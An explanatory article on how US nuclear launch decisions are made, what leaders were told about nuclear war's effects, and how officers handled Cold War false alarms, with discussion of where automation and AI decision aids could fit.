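# Human judgement of consequences in nuclear command, and what automation and AI do to it

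## How a nuclear launch decision is made and where machines enter it

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and passes the order to its forces. American official texts call it nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each has to make sure that its weapons always work on a proper order and never without one. Computers have been part of the system since the 1950s, when the United States began using them to process radar data on incoming bombers. Governments now have to decide how much of the work to give to artificial intelligence (AI).

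A leader might have only minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, using information that machines had gathered and sorted. Researchers have therefore asked how well the people involved understand the consequences of a launch, and whether that understanding would still guide them once a machine warns, advises or acts. The answers depend largely on who judges what, and how quickly. The American procedure has the fullest public record.

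### Who may order a strike

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, a power known as sole authority. The National Security Council put this power in writing in 1948. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces it to August 1945, when Harry Truman took control of the bomb, probably in part because officials had settled most of the plan for Hiroshima without him.

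Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the president's launch order, according to the Congressional Research Service. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

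Much of a launch decision is made years in advance. The president issues guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn it into more detailed instructions, and military planners match weapons to targets while lawyers check the result. This process produces the ready-made strike options in the "black book", which a military aide carries near the president in a briefcase called the "football". Jimmy Carter complained that the original was too dense to use in a hurry, and planners cut it down to a short menu. US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, can build a small new option during a crisis, but a strike with hundreds of weapons against new objectives would take too long to plan.

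### Half an hour, minute by minute

A land-based missile from Russia takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructs what would happen in that time. Bruce Blair had served as a Minuteman launch officer, and the National Security Archive (2019) describes him as the most persistent and best-informed critic of fast launch. His reconstruction is a well-informed outsider's unofficial estimate.

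| Minutes after launch | What happens | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the missile's hot exhaust and send the data to warning teams | Software and analysts |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack | Warning officers: is it real? |
| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, officers call the president and whichever advisers they can reach | Senior officers: whom to wake |
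| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command describes the threat, the options and their consequences, and recommends one | Adviser: which options to show |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles; computers update the predicted targets | Warning officers again |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates and may consult others | President: whether to strike |
| 17–20 | The president names an option and proves his or her identity with a code; the Pentagon war room sends the order | War room: is this the president? |
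| 20–22 | Crews check the order, set targets, unlock the missiles and send the launch signal | Crews: is the order authentic? |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos | Nobody |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States | Nobody |

Warning officers owe their first report after four minutes, when they have little more than satellite data. Software does not make the assessment for them. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study ordered by Congress, describes analysts who interpret the data and take the international situation into account. It also describes a rule that two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar, must agree before officers assess an attack as a real threat. The rule is hard to reconcile with this timeline,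 because the radars contribute nothing until about the tenth minute, and by then, on Blair's schedule, the president has already heard the strike options. Knight-Boyle notes that a president could order a launch before the radar data arrive.

The head of Strategic Command then chooses what to tell the president. This one-minute briefing is the only step in the schedule that explicitly covers the consequences of a strike, and according to Blair it deals mainly with civilian casualties in Russia. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, reports that it may shrink to thirty seconds under a severe threat. The other advisers speak only if the president asks them. Blair writes that in exercises and real missile alerts over the preceding decade, the call often failed to reach them in time, and sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone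 with the head of Strategic Command.

Launch crews check whether an order is authentic. They compare codes in the message with codes from a locked safe, and if the two match, they assume that the president gave the order. The message is about 150 characters long and contains a plan, a launch time and codes, so the crew has no basis for judging whether the order is wise. One crew's refusal would not stop a launch, because each squadron of fifty missiles has five crews of two officers and only two crews need to turn their keys. Nobody can recall a missile after launch.

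Analysts disagree about how long the president would have to decide. Blair's schedule allows seven minutes, or six or less in some high-threat cases. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who estimate less than ten, and Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three at best. They all start from the same half hour and subtract the time needed to establish that an attack is under way and to get the missiles launched, so their estimates differ mostly in how long they think those two steps take.

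The deadline exists because an attack might destroy the missiles in silos and the command system. Ordering retaliation after sensors detect an attack but before the warheads land is called launch on warning. Many American writers call this "launch under attack", though Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, uses that phrase only for a launch after the first explosions. A president has to order a launch within the half hour to use the silo missiles before they are destroyed, but can wait if willing to lose them, because submarines on patrol would survive. Even in Blair's schedule, the submarines begin firing only after the Russian warheads have landed.

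Analysts disagree about whether a president would feel free to wait. Blair (2020) argues in *Loose Cannons* that the war plans have a momentum that can carry a president along. He quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who thought the military had built a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Chambers and colleagues describe a process that moves back and forth between assessing the threat and working out responses, in which a nuclear order is "possible, but not the presumptive outcome". They add that even a president with a mistaken attack report would rarely have good reason to answer with a massive strike from the silos. *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, in War on the Rocks, makes a case for keeping the option despite its risks, because it protects the silo missiles and discourages an enemy from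 trying to destroy them.

The two sides disagree partly because Chambers and colleagues describe what the procedure permits, while Butler and Blair describe what the people running it have trained to expect. Blair wrote in 2018 that exercises still put presidents under pressure to authorise retaliation quickly, even though Barack Obama had told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning. A president with six minutes to decide would probably be swayed more by the expectations of everyone else on the call than by the formal freedom to wait, though nobody has observed a president in that position.

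A missile from a submarine close to the American coast cuts the flight time to about fifteen minutes. By Blair's figures, warning teams need four minutes to make a first report, and the last silo launch comes about ten minutes after the president's order on his 2019 schedule, or under five on the faster figure he gave in 2018. That leaves roughly one to six minutes to reach the president, give the briefing and get a decision, steps that take thirteen minutes in the land-based case. In terms of decision time, Chambers and colleagues worry most about an attack on the national leadership. Stealthy cruise missiles from submarines could be worse still, since Blair expects sensors would probably miss them all the way to their targets.

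The president has sole authority over first use as well as retaliation, but when the president raises the subject first, no incoming warhead sets a deadline and the command centre has time to ask questions. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital interests were at stake. If the answer was no, he would have wanted to talk to the president before anything else happened.

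Little public detail is available on other nuclear states. A British prime minister writes "letters of last resort" to the captains of the missile submarines, with instructions in case all communications are lost. This removes the time pressure, but the prime minister has to decide about a war before knowing anything about it. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry similar orders. China's deterrent depends on enough missiles surviving a first strike to hit back. *IA et nucléaire*, Lautier's second-hand account of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that Chinese researchers fear American AI could find those missiles first. Two of them, at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing, imagine a scenario in which AI cuts the American decision process to ninety seconds, though no one has shown such a capability.

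### Where machines take part

The launch decision chain has long included automation. Hays describes Cold War early-warning radars that filtered cluttered signals automatically, and satellites that by the 1970s could pick out a missile's exhaust plume from the background. Programmers wrote the rules for such systems. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, explains that rule-based software does well with predictable inputs and less well in complex, uncertain situations. Machine learning systems derive their rules from data, and even their builders often cannot trace how a system reached a given result. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that the public does not know how any particular state uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command. The conceivable uses he describes range from auto-complete in a staff officer's word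 processor, which is uncontroversial, to the launch decision itself, which no serious proposal would hand over to AI.

A machine can play four parts in a launch decision. It can detect an event such as a launch. It can give a numerical estimate of something nobody can yet observe, such as how likely the attack is to be real, where the warheads will land or how many people a given option would kill. It can recommend a response by ranking the options or picking one. It can also act, by starting a launch or passing on the order. A system that sorts information, estimates or recommends while a person decides is a decision aid. When Chambers and colleagues wrote in 2019, the US Air Force was leading work on one for the president. They thought it necessary because in the fastest cases a president would probably learn of the situation by voice or video call, without visual models like those officials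 consult when a hurricane approaches.

AI is attractive here because it could save time. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reports that at a debate in January 2025, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued that every minute AI saves in working out what is happening gives the president another minute to think. Lin offers a counterexample from November 1979, when a training tape ended up in a live American warning computer. He thinks an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have declared a real attack, because a good training tape looks exactly like one. It took someone who could look beyond the sensors to catch the error.

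Officials usually describe the human role with the phrase "in the loop". A person is in the loop if a launch cannot happen until that person actively approves it, and on the loop if the machine will launch unless the person steps in to stop it. People are out of the loop if the machine launches and nobody can stop it. The five nuclear powers that Saltini studied all accept the idea of humans in the loop, though it is unclear how far they mean the same thing by it.

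These labels apply to one step at a time. A president who gives the order in the seventeenth minute is in the loop in the strictest sense, even if software raised the alarm, estimated the deaths and picked the recommended option, and the president could not check any of it in seven minutes.

### Knowing, weighing and acting

Such a president understands the consequences if they know what would probably follow from the decision, weigh those outcomes consistently, and act on that knowledge and weighing when deciding. Weighing consistently means that the same number of deaths counts the same however an adviser words it.

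Ronald Reagan understood what nuclear war would mean. He said in 1982 that it "cannot be won and must never be fought", and the television film *The Day After*, about a nuclear attack on America, left him depressed for days. Yet in his memoirs he described having six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen, and asked, "How could anyone apply reason at a time like that?" He never faced that decision, since according to Blair even the worst false alarms of the Cold War did not reach the president. If he had, and had approved the recommended strike because everyone on the line expected him to, he would have known what the order meant, but that knowledge would not have influenced his choice. Better casualty estimates from a machine would have added little to what he already believed, and would not have helped him act on that knowledge.

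No leader has ordered nuclear use on an AI's advice, and the only nuclear attacks in war, in August 1945, came before this procedure existed. Paul Scharre, Mineiro's opponent in the 2025 debate, asked what data anyone would use to train an AI for nuclear war. Researchers who study how people make these decisions have the same problem, so they rely on records of what officials told leaders, false alarms, surveys, and simulated crises in which every player knows that nobody will die.

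## What leaders and officers have been told about the effects of nuclear war

For several years, a small secret group called the Net Evaluation Subcommittee of the National Security Council gave American presidents an annual estimate of how many people a nuclear war would kill. It imagined a war with the Soviet Union a few years ahead, worked out what each side would lose, and presented the results to Dwight Eisenhower and later to John F. Kennedy. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) summarises what the government has declassified.

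| Report | Imagined war | Estimated deaths | Subcommittee's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Soviet attack in 1960 | 46 million Americans with air defences ready, 85 million otherwise | Both countries devastated |
| 1958 | Soviet surprise attack in 1961 | 50 million Americans; 196 million in the Soviet bloc and China within thirty days | "Balance of strength" with the United States |
| 1959 | Soviet attack in 1962, American forces on alert | 60 million Americans within a year; 96 million Soviets | Soviet Union hit harder |
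| 1961 | Soviet surprise attack in 1963 | 48–71 million Americans; 67 million Soviets and 76 million Chinese within a month | Partly still secret |
| 1962 | Vietnam conflict growing into general war in 1965 | Millions on both sides | Balance favours the United States |
| 1963 | Wars in 1964–68, with either side striking first | High on both sides | Neither side escapes very severe damage |

The subcommittee's studies covered more than the explosions. In the 1959 study, fallout caused more than half the deaths on each side. In the 1958 study, fires burned 169,000 square miles of the United States, and hunger and exposure killed people who had survived the attack.

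After hearing the 1958 report, Eisenhower said there was "a human limit" to the devastation people could endure. The report's hypothetical American attack put a weapon on every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people. Eisenhower thought that was enough to paralyse the country and saw no reason to go on to "100 per cent pulverization". He asked for a study of which targets would best deter the Soviet Union. The staff recommended a mixture of military sites and cities, and military planners based the first integrated war plan on that advice.

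Kennedy heard his first briefing in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis. Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, remembered Kennedy turning to him, probably that day, and saying, "And we call ourselves the human race." In 1963 Kennedy concluded from that year's report that the superpowers had reached a stalemate and that striking first no longer gave either side an advantage. This is probably the best example in these records of a damage estimate changing a president's mind about strategy, but the war plan still included an option to strike first. The 1963 report was the last of the series. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had the group abolished by early 1965, arguing that Pentagon offices did the work better.

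### The first integrated war plan

The Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, combined the nuclear forces of the Air Force, Navy and Army in one attack. The first version, SIOP-62, took effect in April 1961. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) reports that the forces on alert would have sent 1,706 weapons to 725 targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. With time to prepare, the full force would have sent more than 3,200 weapons to 1,060 targets.

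In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that the full American nuclear attack would kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union, half the population, along with 104 million in China and 2.6 million in Poland. *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), a post on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted, describes their paper. The historian Fred Kaplan, who saw Navy files before the government closed them again, found a figure of 285 million Soviet and Chinese dead, over 70 million more than the Joint Chiefs' estimate for the same plan. The Joint Chiefs also expected an American first strike to severely damage only 42 per cent of the Soviet Union's strategic attack forces, so anyone who read their whole paper would have learned that killing half the Soviet population would not make Americans safe.

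The attack was large mainly because planners wanted a 90 per cent chance of severe damage to the most important targets and expected only about three weapons in four to get through. If each weapon has an independent chance p of success, the chance that n weapons all fail is (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.75, one weapon is not enough, two give a 94 per cent chance of success and three give 98 per cent, so planners assigned several weapons to the same place. Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, told McNamara that lowering the requirement from 90 to 70 per cent would halve the force needed and that raising it to 99 per cent would double it, which agrees with the formula.

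The trouble is that more than one of those weapons would usually arrive. McNamara saw that sending four weapons to make sure of one meant several explosions and "fantastic" levels of fallout. Planners also gave weapons that missed a score of zero, although Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, pointed out that "misses will kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". For a city like Nagasaki, which the United States had bombed with a single 22-kiloton weapon, their rules called for three weapons of 80 kilotons. (A kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT.)

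Many of the people who saw the plan disliked it. Eisenhower sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to examine it in November 1960, and after hearing the results told an aide that it "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, warned that "our weapons can be a hazard to ourselves as well as our enemy". General David Shoup, the head of the Marines, asked whether the attack could leave out China if China was not fighting. By Kaplan's account, General Thomas Power, whose staff had written the plan, said he hoped nobody would think of that, "because it would really screw up the plan". Shoup answered that a plan that killed millions of Chinese "when it isn't even their war" was not a good one, and later put his objection in writing.

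The plan went into effect anyway. Kistiakowsky himself advised Eisenhower to accept it as the best that could be expected in the circumstances. Eisenhower had only weeks left in office and had spent months pushing the quarrelling services to agree on a single attack plan, so rejecting this one would have meant going back to the separate plans it replaced. McNamara was appalled too, but the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007) describes the first revision on his watch as still massively destructive. Eisenhower and McNamara both knew roughly how many people the plan would kill and thought the number too high. But they had no smaller plan to choose, and the staff that could have written one insisted that the attack only worked as a whole.

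### Blast without fire

Burke and Kistiakowsky also complained that the targeting staff calculated damage from blast alone, the shock wave that crushes buildings, and left out heat, fire and radiation. Lynn Eden found in *Whole World on Fire*, her history of American target planning, that planners went on ignoring fire for more than half a century.

A large nuclear explosion lights fires over a wide area at once. They can merge into a mass fire, or firestorm, which pulls in air at hurricane speed and leaves almost nobody alive. In Eden's example, a 300-kiloton weapon explodes above the Pentagon on a clear day, and within tens of minutes fire covers 40 to 65 square miles, a much larger area than the blast wrecks. By her "very conservative estimate", mass fire doubles the damage from modern weapons.

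*It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004), titled after a phrase in a letter of Burke's, presents documents relevant to Eden's account. After the Second World War, Air Force analysts were used to judging bombs by their blast. They studied how buildings had collapsed in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and by the early 1950s they had a numerical system that predicted blast damage with considerable accuracy. They had no such system for fire, which they thought depended on too many unknowns, and they did little to reduce those unknowns. Before a 1953 test in Nevada, engineers made a house highly fire-resistant so that they could measure the blast damage.

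When Burke, Kistiakowsky and Defense Secretary Thomas Gates objected in 1960, the targeting staff replied the following June that firestorms "may or may not occur". In the 1980s the physicist Harold Brode worked out a way to predict fire damage and argued that it could be as reliable as the blast predictions. Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the staff's deputy director, cancelled the research in the early 1990s, explaining that "fire is gravy" because it just made everything worse.

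Colley's reasoning is sound for a planner who has to be sure of destroying a command post and so should not count on an effect that may not happen. But someone estimating deaths who leaves out fire because it is uncertain is in effect assuming that it kills nobody. The targeting staff used the same blast calculations for both jobs, so leaders saw casualty figures that were too low. The plan also had more weapons than it needed, because planners were adding warheads to do by blast what fire would often have done anyway. It is hard to say how much too low the casualty figures were, because blast would already have killed many of the people inside the burning area.

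Peter Zimmerman (2005) criticized *Whole World on Fire* in a review for Physics Today. He wrote that specialists had always known about fire, that the physicist Hans Bethe had described it publicly in 1950, and that nobody had a reliable way to calculate it until the 1980s. He thought Eden was alleging a conspiracy where he saw only inertia, and he noted that blast had destroyed a larger area of Hiroshima than fire had. Brode (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, defended her, while admitting that he was not a disinterested party. He pointed out that blast starts fires too, and that the American survey teams in Hiroshima and Nagasaki complained that fire damage kept interfering with their blast measurements. He also doubted that there had been any conspiracy.

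Zimmerman's point about missing methods explains the 1950s well, but not why the staff stopped the research once a method existed. Eden's explanation, that organisations keep solving the problems they already know how to solve, fits both periods without assuming a conspiracy. She argues in an article summarised by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), *Underestimating nuclear weapons' effects can cause tragic repetition of past errors*, that physicists' understanding is not enough until it is built into the algorithms war planners use.

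### What Reagan heard and saw

Ronald Reagan received his first full briefing on the war plan on 26 February 1982, when planners were still leaving fire out of their damage estimates. The briefing outline, published in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, includes an estimate that a massive Soviet attack could kill 80 million Americans if there was no civil defence. The outline has no item on the effects of nuclear weapons, though the briefers may have discussed them.

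Some of the options in the briefing outline did not exist. Reagan was due to be told that he could exclude certain cities from an attack. Frank Miller, a former Pentagon official, later explained that the targeting staff had defined "city" in such a way that a strike sparing the cities would still have obliterated them. Truly limited options were not available until the late 1980s. Reagan could therefore have understood the briefing and still misjudged what his order would do.

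In October 1983 Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After*, in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. His *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day records both his depression and the lesson he drew, that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". Five weeks later, two days before the broadcast, he dismissed the film in another *Diary Entry* (1983) as "anti-nuke" propaganda that the administration would use to argue for its existing policy. He was briefed that day on the complete plan for responding to a nuclear attack, which he called "a most sobering experience". He also wrote that the Soviets were so afraid of being attacked that someone ought to tell them nobody intended it.

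The film may not deserve credit for the arms talks that followed, because Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years before he saw it. In his diary, he responds to the same horror by wanting both a stronger deterrent and a calmer adversary, so a vivid picture of the consequences was not enough for him to know which policy would prevent them.

### What researchers know now

Deaths from blast, burns and the first pulse of radiation are the easiest to calculate. They could reach hundreds of millions if the weapons explode over populated areas, according to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon. Fire would kill more people, but how many depends on weather, terrain and what there is to burn.

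Toon estimates that fallout would kill about a tenth as many people as the explosions, whereas Eisenhower's analysts attributed more than half the deaths to it. Much of the difference probably comes from the height at which the weapons explode. Planners in 1960 assumed that every weapon would burst at the surface, with an average yield of 3.8 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), and a surface burst produces far more local fallout than one high in the air. An attack on missile silos would still need many surface bursts, so fallout would still cause a large share of the deaths in that kind of war.

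The effects on climate depend on soot from burning cities. If the fires were hot and large enough, some of the soot would rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that washes it out of the lower air. There it could stay for years, absorbing sunlight and cooling the ground. Scientists who modelled this in the early 1980s called the result nuclear winter. Later studies predicted less cooling than the most extreme early forecasts, but still found that it would be severe after a war between the superpowers.

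Congress requested the National Academies' review *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee proposed four scenarios for future modelling, involving 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. It ran no models, and fallout was outside its remit. It traced the steps from explosion to fire, smoke, climate, crops and society, and found that uncertainty builds up along the way. Researchers know least about how much fuel modern cities contain and how it would burn, and about how governments and markets would respond. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that researchers agree the world would cool substantially if a great deal of soot rose high enough, but disagree about whether it would.

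The best-known famine estimate comes from Lili Xia and colleagues, who published it in *Nature Food* in 2022. They ran a climate model with six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, and fed the results into models of crops and fisheries. They found that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Most of the deaths would be in countries that no weapon had hit. The estimates take the amounts of soot as given and assume that international trade in food stops, so they depend on what governments do as well as on the weather.

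Critics dispute the soot estimates. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, simulated a burning suburb in 2018 and found that little of the smoke reached the stratosphere. Toon and his colleagues replied that the suburb held far too little fuel to represent a dense Asian city. Ross thinks the dispute follows institutional lines, with university scientists finding severe effects and weapons scientists, whose employers benefit from a larger arsenal, playing them down. That may explain some of the tone, but it doesn't fit all the results. Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found in 2020 that smoke from a regional war could cool the climate for about four years if the cities held enough fuel. The two camps seem to differ mainly over how much fuel cities contain, which researchers could measure.

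The United Nations General Assembly has set up a scientific panel to study the effects of nuclear war, its first such study since 1988. Ross expects the report in 2027.

Little of this seems to reach the people who would decide. According to Ross, the Defense Department's assessments have covered only "prompt military effects", such as blast and local fallout. The one-minute briefing in Blair's schedule is mostly about civilian casualties in Russia. No public document shows that a war plan or presidential briefing has included soot or famine, though most of these plans and briefings are secret. If soot and famine have been left out, the reason is probably that nobody can predict them accurately, which is the reason the targeting staff gave for leaving out fire. But a president who heard only the prompt figures would assume the dead would be the enemy's, while on the higher soot estimates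 even an attack that drew no retaliation could starve the country that launched it.

### What launch crews may ask

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force rescue pilot who had served in Vietnam, was training to become a missile launch officer. He asked how he could know that an order to launch had come from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course, and a board later recommended his discharge for failing to show "acceptable qualities of leadership". According to Ron Rosenbaum's articles in *Harper's* (1978) and *Slate* (2011), the official position was that a launch officer did not need to know whether a launch order was lawful. Hering answered that he did need to know, "because I am a human being", but he had not refused to launch.

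Missile crews train mainly on procedure. They practise decoding messages, comparing codes and turning keys on time, and are regularly tested on all of it. When the Air Force uncovered widespread cheating on those tests at Malmstrom base in Montana in 2014, its investigators blamed commanders who treated anything short of a perfect score as failure. The Air Force also screens crews for mental fitness through its Personnel Reliability Program. No such programme covers the president, which is roughly the concern Hering raised.

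Serious arguments support the Air Force's position. Deterrence works only if an enemy believes that retaliation will come, and retaliation would look less certain if every crew debated the order first. Crews also know less than anyone else in the chain of command, since the order names no city and gives no estimate of the dead. Two lieutenants deciding for themselves would be relying on instinct, whereas military lawyers have already reviewed the prepared options.

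However, this argument puts the judgement somewhere else, so it succeeds only if someone else actually makes that judgement. The lawyers reviewed the plan years earlier, for circumstances they had to imagine, and officers in the war room check only that the caller is the president. The need for certain retaliation also does much less to justify quick obedience when the president wants to strike first, because there is no attack to answer. A crew cannot tell whether an order is for retaliation or a first strike, but the people who pass it on can. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018 that an order for first use should require the defense secretary to certify that it is genuine and the attorney general to certify that it is legal. Retaliation would stay as fast as it is now, and a crew that turned its keys in a first strike could at least assume that someone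 besides the president had examined the order.

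## What happened when warning systems were wrong

Officers often have to judge whether a warning is a real nuclear missile attack, though so far none has been. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), records that American command posts held 78 conferences in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 to decide whether something on their sensors threatened North America. Duty officers settled nearly all of these among themselves, but four times they brought in more senior people for a "threat assessment conference". The next step, a "missile attack conference", would have included the president, and by 1980 nobody had ever called one.

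A false alarm is a warning of attack when there is no attack. False alarms are the best evidence of how people treat a machine's warning, because for a few minutes the people on duty do not know whether an attack is under way. The table compares five well-known false alarms.

| Alarm | What the machine reported | What else people could check | Time | Why they rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule radar, October 1960 | Highest alarm level (the moon was rising) | Predicted points of impact | A real attack would have allowed 15–37 minutes | The computer predicted no impacts |
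| US air defence command, November 1979 | About 1,400 Soviet missiles (test software had reached the live screens) | Satellites and radars with direct lines to the command posts | Doubts within 1 minute, verdict in 6–8 | The sensors showed nothing |
| US air defence command, June 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles (a chip had failed) | The same sensors, and other posts' screens | A few minutes | The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern and the screens disagreed |
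| Soviet satellite centre, September 1983 | Five American missiles (sunlight on clouds) | The satellite's own picture | Under 5 minutes | Too few missiles, no launch visible, an unproven system |
| Russian radar, January 1995 | A missile launch (a Norwegian research rocket) | Norway's advance notice, which had probably not reached the operators | Unknown | Unknown |

### Going back to the sensors

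The 1979 alarm looked the most like a real war. According to the U.S. Space Force, staff at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, the headquarters of the US–Canadian air defence command NORAD, were testing new warning software with a simulated world war. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the simulated missiles appeared on the live system for three minutes. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the test data crossed into the live display in a way that NORAD could never reproduce. Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) says the pattern on the screens matched an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos. It also appeared at several command posts at once, so it did not look like a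 local fault.

In a secret memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Jimmy Carter how officers recognized that the alarm was false. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that the warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The screens showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them detected none. The officers ruled out an attack in less than six minutes.

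They could make that comparison only because engineers had given the command posts direct lines to the sensors as well as to NORAD's computers. This weakens Lin's point about the 1979 alarm, because by Brown's account officers caught the error by checking the sensor data rather than by using information from outside the warning system. Software with a direct line to the satellites could have made the same check, but a person who saw only NORAD's processed picture could not have. Lin's argument is stronger for cases where the sensors themselves give false readings.

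At 2:26 in the morning on 3 June 1980, SAC's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later they showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and then the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles too. Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD kept its lines open by constantly sending a dummy message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failed 46-cent circuit was changing some of the zeros to twos, and NORAD had no way of seeing what its equipment was sending out.

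Officers at the command posts told investigators that they doubted the warning because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers jumped about in a way they would not in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The written procedures worked less well. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, so crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. In the Pacific, an airborne command post took off as part of the standard response after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. SAC later told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should check NORAD's warning against the sensors before alerting the bombers. According to the fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated for the White House, another fix was to keep a secure telephone line open between the command centres so that a person could contradict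 a false warning at once.

### What a real attack would look like

When the moon rose through the beams of the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, in October 1960, the computer raised the alarm to its highest level, with a reported certainty of 99.9 per cent according to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015). NORAD had no second sensor to consult. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* (Ray), the Air Force's official history of the early radars, explains that Thule was the first of three planned stations and had been working for only a few days. It also lacked a tracking radar meant partly to reduce false alarms, because the programme had run short of money. The Air Force had asked the designers to screen out meteors and atmospheric effects, but had not listed the moon.

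NORAD's staff rejected the alarm because the computer had not predicted any points of impact, which it should have done in a real attack. The object also took twenty minutes to climb from the lower beam to the upper one, by which time the fastest attack the system was built to catch would have been over. Engineers soon programmed the radar to ignore the moon, and then had to deal with false alarms from passing vehicles and orbiting satellites.

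In a better-known story, a Canadian officer, Air Marshal Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York. The blog Commonplace Facts (2025) tells this story and adds that the radar was reporting a thousand missiles when American intelligence thought the Soviets had four. Ray gives neither reason for doubting the warning. The story may be true, but the missing impact predictions would have been enough on their own.

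Stanislav Petrov was in command at Serpukhov-15, the Soviet satellite warning centre south of Moscow, on the night of 26 September 1983. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then more, five in all. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but they could not see a launch in the satellite picture. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, in Peace Magazine, says he decided in under five minutes, largely on a guess, that the report was false. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculate that the satellite, the sun and the American missile field in Montana were exactly in line at the time of the alarm, so high clouds could have reflected sunlight straight into the sensors.

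*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives his reasons. He thought a surprise American attack was unlikely even in a tense year, expected any attack to involve far more than a handful of missiles, and knew that the system was new and gave false alarms. Physics Today adds that Soviet ground radars, which were more reliable, showed nothing, but this can hardly have helped him decide. Forden and colleagues estimate that the radars gave about fifteen minutes' warning of a thirty-minute flight, so they would also have shown nothing five minutes after a real launch.

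Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. That was a fair guess about the American war plan of 1983, which still had no truly limited options. The same reasoning would be less reliable against an enemy that had such options, and an attacker who knew that warning officers thought this way could start with a few missiles aimed at the leadership.

Politics was a less dependable clue. Three weeks before Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner, and Soviet leaders feared that a coming NATO exercise was cover for an invasion. Someone could have taken these as reasons to believe the warning. Petrov relied on a more general expectation that a nuclear war would grow out of a long crisis or a conventional war. Podvig finds the same expectation throughout the Soviet forces and thinks it helped officers recognise malfunctions. This expectation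 would not help during an actual crisis, when a false alarm would do the most harm.

Distrust of new equipment has a similar weakness. The Thule radar was a few days old, NORAD's computer system had come into use in 1979, the year of its false alarm, and the Soviet satellites had entered service nine months before Petrov's. All of them deserved some suspicion. An officer whose system had been right for ten years would find a false alarm much harder to dismiss, so more reliable machines could weaken one of the checks that worked in these cases.

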